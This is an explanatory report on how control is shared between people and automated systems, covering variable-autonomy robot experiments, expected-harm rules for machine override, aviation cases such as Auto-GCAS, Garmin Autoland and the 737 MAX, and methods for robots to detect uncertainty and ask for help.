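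By NASA's account, a generative AI model chose the waypoints for two drives by the Perseverance rover in December 2025, using images from orbit and terrain data. Human planners usually make this decision. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Engineers ran the commands through a software replica of the rover before sending them, and people still decided whether the rover would carry out the plan. Two drives are too few to show whether the AI plans better or worse than people do.

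Setting limits in advance suits Mars because the ground hardly changes between when it is photographed and when the rover drives over it, nobody is in the way, and a rover that stops can usually wait a day for help. In a building with a gas leak, a plan may be out of date within minutes, and a robot that stops in the stairwell can block the only way out.

### Who may switch control, and on what signal

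Under variable autonomy, the division of control between the operator and the robot can change during a mission. Reinmund and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on it from 2010 to 2021, most often about search and rescue or military robots. They found that the systems differ in who may start a switch. In some, only the operator may do so, though the robot can request it. In one such system, the robot requested a change when it predicted that it might fail, and the operator could refuse. In others, software switches control by itself. In mixed-initiative systems, both the operator and the software may switch control.

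Software that shifts control between a person and a robot needs a signal to act on. The signal can come from the task, such as the number of vehicles one person is supervising, or from the operator, whose stress some researchers have measured with eye trackers and wristbands. It can also come from the robot, such as a weakening radio link or growing uncertainty about its position, or from the surroundings, such as bad weather. Any of these signals can be misleading. For example, a wristband might detect that a firefighter is stressed, but if she is stressed because the robot is doing something wrong, giving it more control would be the wrong response.

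Designers can also decide in advance when the robot's level of autonomy will change. In a method called Assigned Responsibility, they divide the task into segments and set a level for each. This makes it easier to comply with rules about where a robot may act alone, but harder to respond to unexpected events.

The evidence on all these methods comes mostly from artificial settings. Half of the 28 experiments in the review took place in virtual environments, and most of the rest in test arenas or indoor obstacle courses. At least 11 used students as operators, and five used members of the research team.

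### Three experiments on switching

A group led from the University of Birmingham has run careful tests of ways to divide control between a person and a robot. In the earliest, *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016), 24 people guided a simulated robot through a maze-like arena and back, and 23 of them produced usable data. Each person did this once by steering only, once by clicking destinations and letting the robot drive, and once free to switch between the two.

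The researchers deliberately made each method harder to use. In one part of the arena, artificial noise disrupted the laser sensor the robot used to drive itself. In another, the operator had to judge whether pictures of three-dimensional objects showed the same object, which left little attention for steering.

For a later simulation, Chiou and colleagues brought back 16 of these people and added software that could switch control. They then moved to a real robot in a university building, where 12 people searched offices for victims and hazard signs. A toy meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. The averages were:

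| Experiment | Who controls the robot | Time (seconds) | Collisions | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 23 people | Operator steers throughout | 430 | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| | Robot drives to chosen points | 484 | 0.61 | 35.2 |
| | Operator switches | 414 | 0.57 | 41.4 |
| Simulation, 16 of the same people | Operator switches (earlier result) | 419 | 0.63 | 43.6 |
| | Software switches | 392 | 0.81 | 28.9 |
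| | Both can switch | 374 | 0.38 | 33.2 |
| Real robot, 12 people | Operator steers throughout | 366 | 0.25 | 38.9 |
| | Operator switches | 328 | 0.08 | 25.9 |
| | Both can switch | 350 | 0.08 | 29.9 |

Letting the operator switch worked well both times the researchers compared it with steering alone. In the 2016 simulation, it saved only 16 seconds, or about 4%, but it cut collisions by three quarters. With the real robot, it saved 38 seconds. The simulation was a favourable test because each method had a stretch where it was bound to struggle, and operators had practised with both disruptions beforehand. A firefighter may not know dust has disrupted the robot's sensor until the robot hits a wall.

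The advantage of letting the software switch too is less certain. In the second simulation, people were 44 seconds faster when both they and the software could switch than when only they could. But they had done the operator-only run seven months earlier, so they may have improved with practice, as Chiou and colleagues acknowledge. The software started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and none for four of the 16 people. Those few switches probably don't account for the whole gain, unless knowing the software was there helped people. One participant said that even a completely neglected robot would "do something meaningful".

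The advantage disappeared with the real robot. When both the operator and the software could switch control, the average time was between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. With only 12 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the way operators and software interacted may also explain the result.

### How a person and a robot fight over control

The software decided when to switch by comparing the robot's speed with the speed that an ideal planner would choose on the way to the goal. The planner knew the map but not about unexpected obstacles. To avoid reacting to every brief pause, the software kept a running average of the gap between the two speeds:

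new average = 0.06 × latest gap + 0.94 × previous average

In the simplest version, control switched between the person and the robot once the average exceeded 0.07 metres per second. Chiou and colleagues chose 0.06 and 0.07 by searching for the values that best matched when operators in the 2016 experiment had switched control.

Suppose a robot that has been keeping up perfectly suddenly stops. The software caps the speed gap at 0.1 metres per second. After five readings, the average gap is 0.027, so a short pause does not switch control. At the twentieth reading, the average reaches 0.071 and control switches.

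In a pilot test, this version switched far too often. Chiou and colleagues replaced the sharp threshold with a gradual one and prevented the software from switching while the robot was reversing, since the driver was probably trying to get it out of a corner.

This exception covered only one of the good reasons for leaving the ideal path. In the university building, some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, while others were still steering the robot carefully past a box that was not on the map. The software detected a lack of progress and switched to autonomous driving, and the operator, who had not finished, switched back. When both could switch, the mode changed about 15 times per run, and the software started about three of those changes. When only the operator could switch, it changed nine times. The more often the software switched, the longer the run took. Switching back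 and forth may have wasted time, or the software may have stepped in more for people who were already struggling.

The software and the operator could each undo the other's choice, and a pause of a couple of seconds after each switch was too short to prevent the conflict. The software also measured progress towards a destination that the operator had temporarily abandoned. Participants generally trusted the software but found it intrusive at times, and some thought it unnecessary because switching by themselves was easy enough.

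Chiou and colleagues suggest that the software should try to infer what the operator intends and explain its reasons for a handover. It could also negotiate with the operator, who could refuse a handover in the middle of a manoeuvre, but the software could insist on one in a critical situation. They did not test these suggestions, and letting the software insist raises the question of when a machine should overrule a person.

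Practice may also help. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, had 20 people each complete five runs with a simulated robot. For ten of them, both the person and the software could switch control. Between the first and last runs, this group's average trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 out of 5, and their ratings of how well person and robot understood each other rose from 4.15 to 4.8. Those who reported better understanding switched control less often and finished faster.

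In the group of ten where only the person could switch, the rises were smaller and not statistically significant. The study found no significant difference in trust between the groups, so it does not establish that sharing the ability to switch builds more trust. The task was also a drive to a fixed point and back, which gave operators less reason to leave the path than they had in the offices.

### Writing the division down

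Webb and Hunt propose that a team write a concept of operations before the mission, describing how people and robots will work together. It would state which tasks a robot may do alone, which need supervision and which need a person at the controls. It would also state what triggers a change in the level of autonomy, with numerical thresholds if the robot is to start the change itself. Other parts would cover what the robot must report, when it must signal uncertainty, which actions are forbidden, and how far users, commanders, technicians and manufacturers are each responsible.

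The level of autonomy would depend on trust and on what is morally at stake. A trusted rover mapping an empty building could have full autonomy, while an unreliable drone near civilians would have to move to a lower level, with either a person taking over or the drone handing back control. Webb and Hunt say less about a robot that the team distrusts but that can do little harm. The team might sensibly let it work and check its results later.

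For the gas leak, some entries might read:

| Situation | What the robot may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor, link working | Drive by itself | Robot, unless the firefighter stops it |
| Closed door | Wait and send a picture | Firefighter |
| Link lost | Force no doors and return to the stairs | Firefighter, in advance |
| Operator has taken the controls | Suggest a switch but not make one | Firefighter |

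The last entry would have prevented the fights in the university building, but the crew would lose the software's help when an operator is too distracted to notice a suggestion. A written rule cannot remove this trade-off, but it lets the crew choose calmly and learn what they chose before they need it.

Webb and Hunt expect such a document to increase trust across the team, because people would know what to expect and who is responsible, but they have not tested this. They concede that a crew meeting an unfamiliar robot at an emergency will have little time to write one, and suggest that fire services and armed forces might adopt standard versions.

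### Passing moral choices to a person

A robot may also face a choice that people do not want a machine to make. Verhagen and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a firefighting robot should recognise when a situation is morally sensitive and pass the decision to a human operator. The aim is "meaningful human control", which means roughly that people can direct the machine for reasons they understand, and that someone can answer for the result.

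In experiments on morally sensitive situations, Verhagen found that people preferred being more involved to having a more autonomous machine. They also took on more moral responsibility when the machine explained the possible consequences. However, people who feel responsible don't necessarily decide well. The military cadets who changed their answers after an adviser's recommendation were also making the decision themselves, and a robot could influence a firefighter in the same way by selectively mentioning consequences.

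The greater difficulty is that the robot must first recognise that there is a choice to make. Suppose the man on the second floor tells the stairwell robot that his neighbour upstairs cannot walk. The robot can lead him out or climb on to the neighbour. Its navigation software represents these options as two destinations at different distances, and nothing in the map marks the choice between them as a decision about whose life to put at risk.

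A robot that tries to detect morally sensitive choices and refer them to a person will miss some and flag others unnecessarily. In a hypothetical search, a robot makes 200 choices, ten of them morally sensitive. If it recognises eight of the ten and wrongly flags 19 of the other 190, the firefighter receives 27 requests and never hears about two choices she should have made. If the robot flags choices more readily, it will miss fewer sensitive ones but send her more unnecessary requests, and she may start to approve them without thinking.

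A simple rule, such as requiring the robot to ask its operator whenever it detects a person, means the software doesn't have to make moral judgements. But the rule fails if smoke hides the person, the robot mistakes them for a pile of blankets, or the link to the operator is down.

Another approach is to show the person what the robot is about to do, so that she can spot moral choices herself. Verhagen designed a firefighting system, TEAMS, in which the robot proposes each intermediate destination, explains it and drives there by itself. A firefighter who sees "next: exit" on the screen could realise that the robot is about to leave the neighbour behind, even if the robot has not detected a moral choice. But she has to be looking at the screen at that moment, and she may be busy with her other robot in the basement.

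## When should the machine's decision override the person's?

A machine overrides a person when its decision takes effect against the person's, or before the person has made one. If the firefighter is watching the basement robot when the stairwell robot turns for the exit, nobody decides what to do about the neighbour upstairs, and the robot's plan goes ahead. That robot should have waited for her. In other cases, waiting does more harm than a machine's mistake would. Most of the evidence on overriding comes from aviation, where engineers have built several systems that can take the controls from a pilot.

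### Comparing expected harm

A reasonable rule is to let the machine decide when its decision has a lower expected harm than the decision of a person who may answer late or wrongly. Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all outcomes.

Suppose the basement robot reaches the main gas valve while its gas reading is climbing. It can close the valve or back out, and either mistake would do equal harm. The robot chooses wrongly in 2% of such cases, and the firefighter in 1% of those she answers in time. A late answer counts as a failure because by then the gas has reached the boiler.

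A person who is wrong in 1% of the decisions she makes in time has half the error rate of a robot that fails in 2% of cases, but she also fails whenever she is late. If she answers in time in 60% of cases, she fails in 40.6% overall, about 20 times the robot's rate, because she is late in 40% and wrong in 1% of the remaining 60%. If she answers in time in 99% of cases, she fails in 1.99%, which is very slightly better than the robot. Her better judgement therefore helps only if she is almost never late.

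She could also have the first say, with the robot acting by itself only if she has not answered when time runs out:

| Answers that arrive in time | Firefighter decides | Robot decides | Robot decides only if she is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.6% fail | 2% fail | 1.4% fail |
| 90% | 10.9% fail | 2% fail | 1.1% fail |
| 99% | 1.99% fail | 2% fail | 1.01% fail |

The last arrangement is the best in every row, but only if the robot can still act effectively at the last moment and waiting does no harm before then. The other columns also depend on assumptions. If the robot could wait somewhere safe, a late answer would do little harm and the case for overriding her would mostly disappear. The 2% must also be true of this basement, not only of the clean buildings where the manufacturer tested the robot.

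### The cost of acting when nothing is wrong

The valve example starts with a real emergency. A machine that is always on guard will also sometimes act when there is no emergency, and its total expected harm has to include this:

harm = emergencies × failure rate × harm per failure + needless interventions × harm of each

Suppose a fire service carries out 10,000 searches, and a robot meets a real emergency in ten of them. At the rates above, the robot fails in 0.2 of these emergencies on average, and a person who is on time 60% of the time fails in 4.06. But the robot also intervenes needlessly in 1,000 searches, and each needless intervention does a hundredth as much harm as a failure in an emergency. Together, these interventions do as much harm as ten failures, so the robot does more harm than the person. It does less harm only if it intervenes needlessly in fewer than 386 searches. With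 100 needless interventions, for example, its total harm is equivalent to 1.2 failures, compared with the person's 4.06.

Even a machine that performs excellently in emergencies may not be one that should be given authority to act, because emergencies are rare and it could intervene needlessly during ordinary work. Needless interventions also do indirect harm, since people tend to switch off safety systems that annoy them.

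### Correct commands that pilots did not follow

Many cockpit systems issue commands but leave the pilot to carry them out. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate to give opposite commands, directed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. But an air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend, and they followed the controller. The cargo crew obeyed their system and descended too. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

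The Russian crew were alert and responded quickly, but the system and the controller gave them conflicting instructions. German investigators found that the rules for which one to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. Under international rules, pilots must now follow the system's command over the controller's. Airbus has gone further and built an autopilot mode that can carry out the system's command automatically.

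Pilots have also disregarded warnings that they were flying too close to the ground. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, a case study by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, explains that ground-warning systems have greatly reduced crashes in aviation generally, but give so many unnecessary warnings that some pilots turn them off. A warning also cannot help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot may respond wrongly. A review in 2005 and 2006 found that US fighters were still crashing into the ground at the same rate despite numerous warning systems.

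### A system that waits until the last moment

The US Air Force uses the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which briefly takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. It is meant for pilots who have lost track of which way is up or have passed out from the force of a tight turn. Engineers worked on it for about 30 years before the Air Force began installing it in F-16s in 2014.

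The system locates the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain and compares its projected flight path with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times their normal weight. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear.

The engineers had to decide how late the system should act. In test flights, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their comfort, then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The results showed that pilots regard an automatic pull-up as a nuisance if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still clear the ground.

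Earlier research had found that even a pilot who knows what is happening needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery after a warning. To leave that much time, a warning must come at least half a second before pilots think one is needed. Niedober and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a ground warning for fighters that is both useful and never a nuisance. An automatic recovery can wait longer because it needs no reaction time. But errors in the system's sensors, terrain map and prediction of the aircraft's path must all fit within the 1.5 seconds between when pilots first see a need to act and the last moment a recovery can begin.

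This is close to the last column of the table above. The pilot has every chance to act, and the machine steps in only when a pilot reacting to a warning would be too late. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the designers ranked their aims. The system must first do no harm, then not impede the mission, and only then avoid a collision. Avoiding collisions ranks last, even though it is the system's purpose, because needless interventions are also dangerous. A fighter flies low on purpose, and a system that pulled it up in the middle of an attack could get the pilot killed.

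Auto-GCAS works without any action from the pilot, but the pilot keeps some authority. Pilots can switch the system on or off, and Defence Blog notes that it has an override.

### What the saves show

Auto-GCAS has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory helped develop the system and so has an interest in a high count, but some of the cases leave little room for doubt. *Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre. The system detected the coming crash and rolled the aircraft upright. An unconscious pilot can't respond, so almost any machine that works would be better.

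AFRL also says that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. This figure comes from tests and past accidents. Confirming it would require a count of the crashes that the system failed to prevent, as well as the 12 pilots it saved. The number of pilots saved also doesn't show how often the system pulls up needlessly.

### What made test pilots trust it

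Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots cared most that the system avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably in tests and because it pulled up the way they had been trained to. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as the system gets closer to acting, and pilots said this helped them anticipate it.

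Pilots generally want to be in control, but most accepted that the system should act first and tell them afterwards. This is level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation. When Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers for the highest level they would be comfortable with, 80% chose level 7. In the related study of the pilots, 65% gave the same answer.

These people had helped test the system before it entered service. Niedober and colleagues acknowledge that a pilot who first meets it in a squadron may be more suspicious. The pilot may instead trust it too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could fly more aggressively, believing Auto-GCAS will always save them, and could use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can get.

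That would reduce the benefit but is unlikely to cancel it. If the system prevents 98% of the crashes that would otherwise happen, pilots would have to get into this kind of trouble 50 times as often for as many to die as without it. However, the 98% applies to past accidents, and pilots who deliberately fly at the system's limits might get into situations that its designers never tested.

### The same idea in a small aeroplane

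NASA has developed a ground-collision system for small private aircraft, which have far more fatal accidents than airliners. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a version adapted to the Cessna 172, a common four-seat aeroplane. In more than 60,000 simulated emergencies, it prevented 98.45% of crashes, about the same rate as the Air Force claims for its fighters.

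To measure needless interventions, researchers replayed position data through the software that Cessna 172s had broadcast on real flights near Los Angeles between January and April 2021. The data covered 8,241 flight segments, or about 3,377 hours of flying. The software would have taken over at least once in 34.05% of the segments, mostly near runways. The system was not on board during these flights, so no pilot experienced a takeover.

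Many of these activations happened in "touch-and-go" practice, in which a student pilot lands or nearly lands and then climbs away for another circuit. The software could not distinguish an aircraft about to land from one about to crash into the ground. The designers had blocked activations inside a rectangle around each known runway. In one month's data, 34% of segments had an activation with these rectangles, compared with 60% without them. But aircraft often drifted just outside a rectangle, and some landed where the software had no runway on record. An automatic pull-up during a landing could itself endanger the aircraft.

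The true rate of needless activations may be lower than 34%. The broadcasts did not include the aircraft's bank angle, so the researchers had to estimate it, and a few activations came from errors in the recorded altitude. Others were arguably justified, as when a pilot practised emergency landings away from an airport. Even so, the version they tested activates needlessly too often to be given authority to take the controls. It protects as well as the fighter's system and differs only in the harm from needless activations.

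### The first emergency landing by Autoland

Emergency Autoland, a system from the American electronics company Garmin, takes control of an aircraft for much longer than a few seconds. It chooses an airport, flies there, talks to air traffic control in a synthetic voice, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Anyone on board can start it with a button, and it can also start by itself. The Air Current, an aviation news service, traces the idea to a 1999 crash that killed the golfer Payne Stewart and five others, after their jet lost cabin pressure and flew on for hours with an unresponsive crew.

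On 20 December 2025, a twin-engined King Air left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, it suddenly lost cabin pressure, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. Garmin's system detected the loss of pressure, began an emergency descent and engaged Autoland, which headed for an airport near Denver and announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. The announcement was wrong, since both pilots were conscious. They could have cancelled the landing at any time, but they let the system land the aircraft, which it did safely.

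The pilots have not given a public account, but King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* includes a statement from their company explaining why they left Autoland in control. They were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft, and they did not know why the pressure had failed. The system was also "all-or-nothing", so they could not use only part of it. They monitored it and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

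Critics asked why two capable pilots had left a machine in charge. AvBrief's *So Who's Really in Charge Here?* doubts that Garmin had simulated this scenario before the system was approved. The aircraft's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that a partially incapacitated pilot may use it too. Autoland also met a lower standard of reliability than airliners' automatic landing systems must meet. Garmin argued that an aircraft without a working pilot will very probably crash anyway.

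That argument is the expected-harm rule, and it shows why the Colorado case is harder than the one Garmin designed for. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland fails in one landing in 100. That is far better than near-certain death for passengers whose pilot is unconscious, but two healthy pilots on an ordinary day would fail much less often. The King Air's crew were somewhere in between, and they had a further reason for caution that their company did not mention. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often without the person noticing, so a pilot whose mask leaked might feel able to fly.

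The crew did have less information and control than a supervisor should. The Air Current reports that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again, and that the crew could use only the emergency radio frequency unless they cancelled Autoland. The manual's description of the system leaves out the first limit. Pilots who expect the machine to break off a bad approach may wait too long to do so themselves. Such a system also affects others in the air and on the ground. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers, says that the people who manage air traffic are still not well informed about machines that take over from a crew.

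The FAA said it was investigating, and AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that the NTSB was too. Neither agency appears to have published findings by October 2026. A Garmin spokeswoman told AIN (2026) that the system performed as expected and that the company is learning from the event. More than 2,500 aircraft now carry Autoland, but this is still its only recorded use in an emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). Even a system that failed half the time would have a 50% chance of succeeding on its first use, so the evidence for Autoland's reliability still comes almost entirely from tests.

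### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down without instruction from the pilots, and it played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people. The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to raise the nose in some manoeuvres. If a wing meets the air at too steep an angle, it stalls and no longer provides enough lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to lower the nose when a sensor showed too steep an angle.

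The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still showed too steep an angle, MCAS activated again five seconds later. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, expecting crews to recognise any malfunction as a familiar problem with the tail's motor and deal with it within seconds.

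On 29 October 2018, the sensor measuring the angle of the nose to the airflow read about 21 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. In response, MCAS, the aircraft's automated control software, pushed the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer, who could not keep the nose up. All 189 people on board died. The day before, another crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, had met the same fault in the same aircraft. They cut power to the motor that MCAS used to move the tail and completed the flight.

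Boeing then sent airlines a bulletin on how to cut the power. When an Ethiopian Airlines MAX had a similar sensor failure on 10 March 2019, its crew cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. They apparently restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board. Telling the crew how to stop MCAS therefore did not make up for giving it so much control over the aircraft.

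The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the plane's nose going down, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off at the same time. Boeing had in effect assumed that pilots would almost always react in time, but had created conditions that made this unlikely.

An average error rate would have hidden the danger. A sensor that fails once in 100,000 flights makes the machine look very safe, but on the flight where the sensor fails, the machine is wrong every time it acts. The expected-harm rule has to compare the person and the machine in the situations where they disagree. Suppose that over some period a faulty sensor causes MCAS to act wrongly against a crew 20 times, and a crew wrongly counteracts MCAS five times. The crew is then right in 20 of the 25 conflicts, however reliable the machine is on other flights.

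Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it never moves the tail further than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

### What separates the good cases from the bad one

| | Auto-GCAS | Autoland | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the person have acted in time? | Almost never | Not if unconscious; the Colorado crew could have | Yes, and the Lion Air crew did |
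| What the machine acts on | Position, flight path and terrain map, with a margin for errors | Low cabin pressure and a sustained automatic descent, or a button | One sensor |
| How long it keeps control | Until the aircraft is clear of the ground | Until the aircraft has stopped | Repeatedly, for as long as the sensor reading stays high |
| What crews knew | Its purpose, its limits and when it was about to act | How to start and stop it, but less about its limits | At first, nothing |

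The most important difference is in the top row. A machine has the strongest claim to override a person who cannot work out what is wrong and respond in the time available. Its claim is much weaker against a person who is awake and resisting, though it still has some force because that person may be wrong. In 2009, a co-pilot of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic kept pulling the nose up while a warning sounded that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

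Either the person or the machine may be wrong, so when they disagree, the machine should check its evidence against a second source, as the redesigned MCAS does. People also need independent evidence, which the Patriot crews in Iraq largely lacked.

Letting people override the machine also carries a risk, because a disoriented pilot who can cancel a mistaken pull-up can also cancel a correct one. For Auto-GCAS this risk is small, since the manoeuvre is brief and is what the pilot would have wanted. When a machine keeps control for half an hour, the greater danger is that it is wrong and nobody can stop it, so an override is worth having even if people sometimes misuse it.

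The basement robot could reasonably have the authority to cut its own motors when gas nears an explosive level, because a spark could ignite the gas before the firefighter had time to answer. But its only gas sensor is unreliable in thick dust, so it would stop needlessly in dusty rooms, perhaps while blocking the way to a casualty. The robot should have a second sensor of a different kind before it gets that authority, and the firefighter should know how to restart it.

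## Can a robot tell when it needs a person?

The firefighter tells the basement robot to search the room next to the boiler, but there is a room on each side of the boiler. Another firefighter would ask which one she meant, but the robot will ask only if its software detects that the instruction is unclear. Detecting an unclear instruction is harder than detecting a lost radio link or a high gas reading.

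A robot may need a person when an instruction is ambiguous, when its surroundings are unlike those its designers prepared it for, or when what it is doing isn't working. A person can help more in some of these cases than in others. If a firefighter's instruction could refer to either of two rooms, only she knows which one she meant. If the robot is in a smoke-filled cellar unlike anything it was prepared for, she may know no more about the cellar than it does, though she can call it back. If its gripper keeps slipping off a door handle, she can tell it to stop trying.

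### Why a robot's raw confidence misleads

Some robots plan with a large language model, software that predicts text piece by piece and gives each possible piece a probability. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) explain why these probabilities are a poor measure of the robot's confidence in its plan. Language models can give a high probability to a wrong plan. The probability of a whole sentence also tends to shrink as the sentence gets longer, so a short wrong plan can get a higher probability than a long correct one. When the researchers turned the choice into a multiple-choice question, one model, GPT-3.5, favoured answers labelled D and E over those labelled A and B.

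Other robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera pictures and a written instruction and produces movements directly. *SAFE* (2025) tested whether the probabilities inside such models reveal that a robot is failing. With two robot models on new simulated tasks, four measures of raw confidence scored between 54 and 62, where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. Small detectors trained on examples of success and failure scored 77 and 78. The models therefore contained useful information about failure, but their raw confidence reflected little of it.

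A robot that asked for help with every new task would often interrupt someone unnecessarily. *SAFE* reports that vision-language-action models succeed in 30% to 60% of attempts at new tasks, compared with as many as 80% to 90% of attempts at tasks they have trained on.

### From confidence to a question

Ren and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold based on a system's record on cases with known answers. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the probability it gives each letter is used as its confidence in that option. Because every answer is a single letter, the length of the plan no longer affects the confidence score.

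Before the robot goes to work, its engineers collect known cases and mark the correct option in each. They score each case as 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option, so a high score means the model did badly.

In an invented example, a fire service has 99 such cases from practice searches and permits an error in 15% of new ones. The engineers multiply 99 + 1 by 0.85, which gives 85. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and find that the 85th is 0.70. From then on, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.70, or 0.30. In the basement, its options are:

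| Option | Confidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the room on the left | 0.55 | Yes |
| Search the room on the right | 0.35 | Yes |
| Search the boiler room again | 0.06 | No |
| Return to the stairs | 0.03 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.01 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks the firefighter to choose between left and right. If the confidences had been 0.75 and 0.15, only the left-hand room would have remained and the robot would have gone there without asking. It would also have asked if no option had reached 0.30.

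### What the guarantee covers

The added 1 in the calculation stands for the new case. If the new case is the same kind as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has an 85% chance of being among the lowest 85. When it is, the correct option has a confidence of at least 0.30, so the robot keeps that option.

The robot is guaranteed to keep the correct option with a probability of at least 85%, averaged over new cases and over possible sets of 99 calibration cases. With about one set in 100, it would keep the correct option less than 76% of the time. Ren and colleagues reduced this risk by using 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that the promised rate holds for 99 sets in 100.

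The 85% guarantee covers all cases, including those in which the robot asks for help, so the robot can be wrong more than 15% of the time when it acts alone. If it asks in 60 of 100 cases and acts alone in 40, all 15 permitted errors could be among those 40, an error rate of 37.5%. Every error also counts the same under the guarantee, whether the robot searches an empty room first or forces a door in a room full of gas.

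A fire service could permit fewer errors, but the robot would then ask for help more often. With 99 cases and a permitted error of 1%, the threshold depends entirely on the worst case, and the robot would probably ask about almost everything. A long search also involves many decisions. If the robot had an independent 85% chance of being right at each of ten steps, it would get all ten right only 20% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences, scoring each by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step.

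The robot will complete 85% of its tasks only if three other conditions also hold: the person chooses correctly whenever the correct option is offered, the model receives an accurate description of the scene, and the robot can carry out the plan. The last condition did not always hold in a test with a physical robot in an office kitchen. With a target of 85%, the robot arrived at a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%.

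The method can also require a lot of help from the person. In 50 trials, a physical arm that sorted toy food had a correct plan 76% of the time, close to the target of 75%, compared with 41% when it never asked for help. But it asked at least once in 92% of trials. With a simpler rule, which added up raw confidences, the robot needed help at 72% of steps to do as well, compared with 58% with conformal prediction.

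### When the new place is different

The argument about 100 equally likely places fails if the new case is of a different kind. Suppose the 99 practice searches were in clean, well-lit buildings and this basement is full of smoke. The model's confidence in the correct option might now fall below 0.30 in 40% of cases, and the robot would discard that option each time, although the threshold and the promised 15% would not have changed.

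The robot might not even ask for help more often. If smoke hides the door on the right, it could give the left-hand room a confidence of 0.95 and drive in. The fire service would need calibration cases from smoky buildings, not more from clean ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies a related remedy for failure detectors, training and calibrating them on deliberately altered scenes.

### Detecting that an action is failing

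A robot that has picked the right room may still fail to open the door. The detector in *SAFE* computes a failure score at every step from the internal values of the robot's model, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Engineers set the threshold so that at most a chosen share of successful runs would trigger a false alarm.

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) object in *FailureSpot* that this detector is trained to treat every moment of a failed attempt as failure, even the beginning, when the robot was still doing well. As a result, its alarms can come too early or too late. They instead look for signs such as a frozen arm or successive plans that contradict each other, and have people mark the moment of failure in the runs where the detector is least certain. They tested this only in simulation.

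Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a detector on the part of each failed run before the mistake became apparent. They then measured how often it raised an alarm no later than that moment, which another AI model had identified from video. These are the average results from simulated tasks in which a robot arm handled objects:

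| Aim of the threshold | Familiar tasks: failures caught in time | Familiar tasks: false alarms | New tasks: failures caught in time | New tasks: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% false alarms | 53% | 9% | 35% | 16% |
| At most 20% false alarms | 73% | 19% | 62% | 37% |
| At most 20% false alarms and at least 35% of failures caught in time | 58% | 10% | 37% | 16% |

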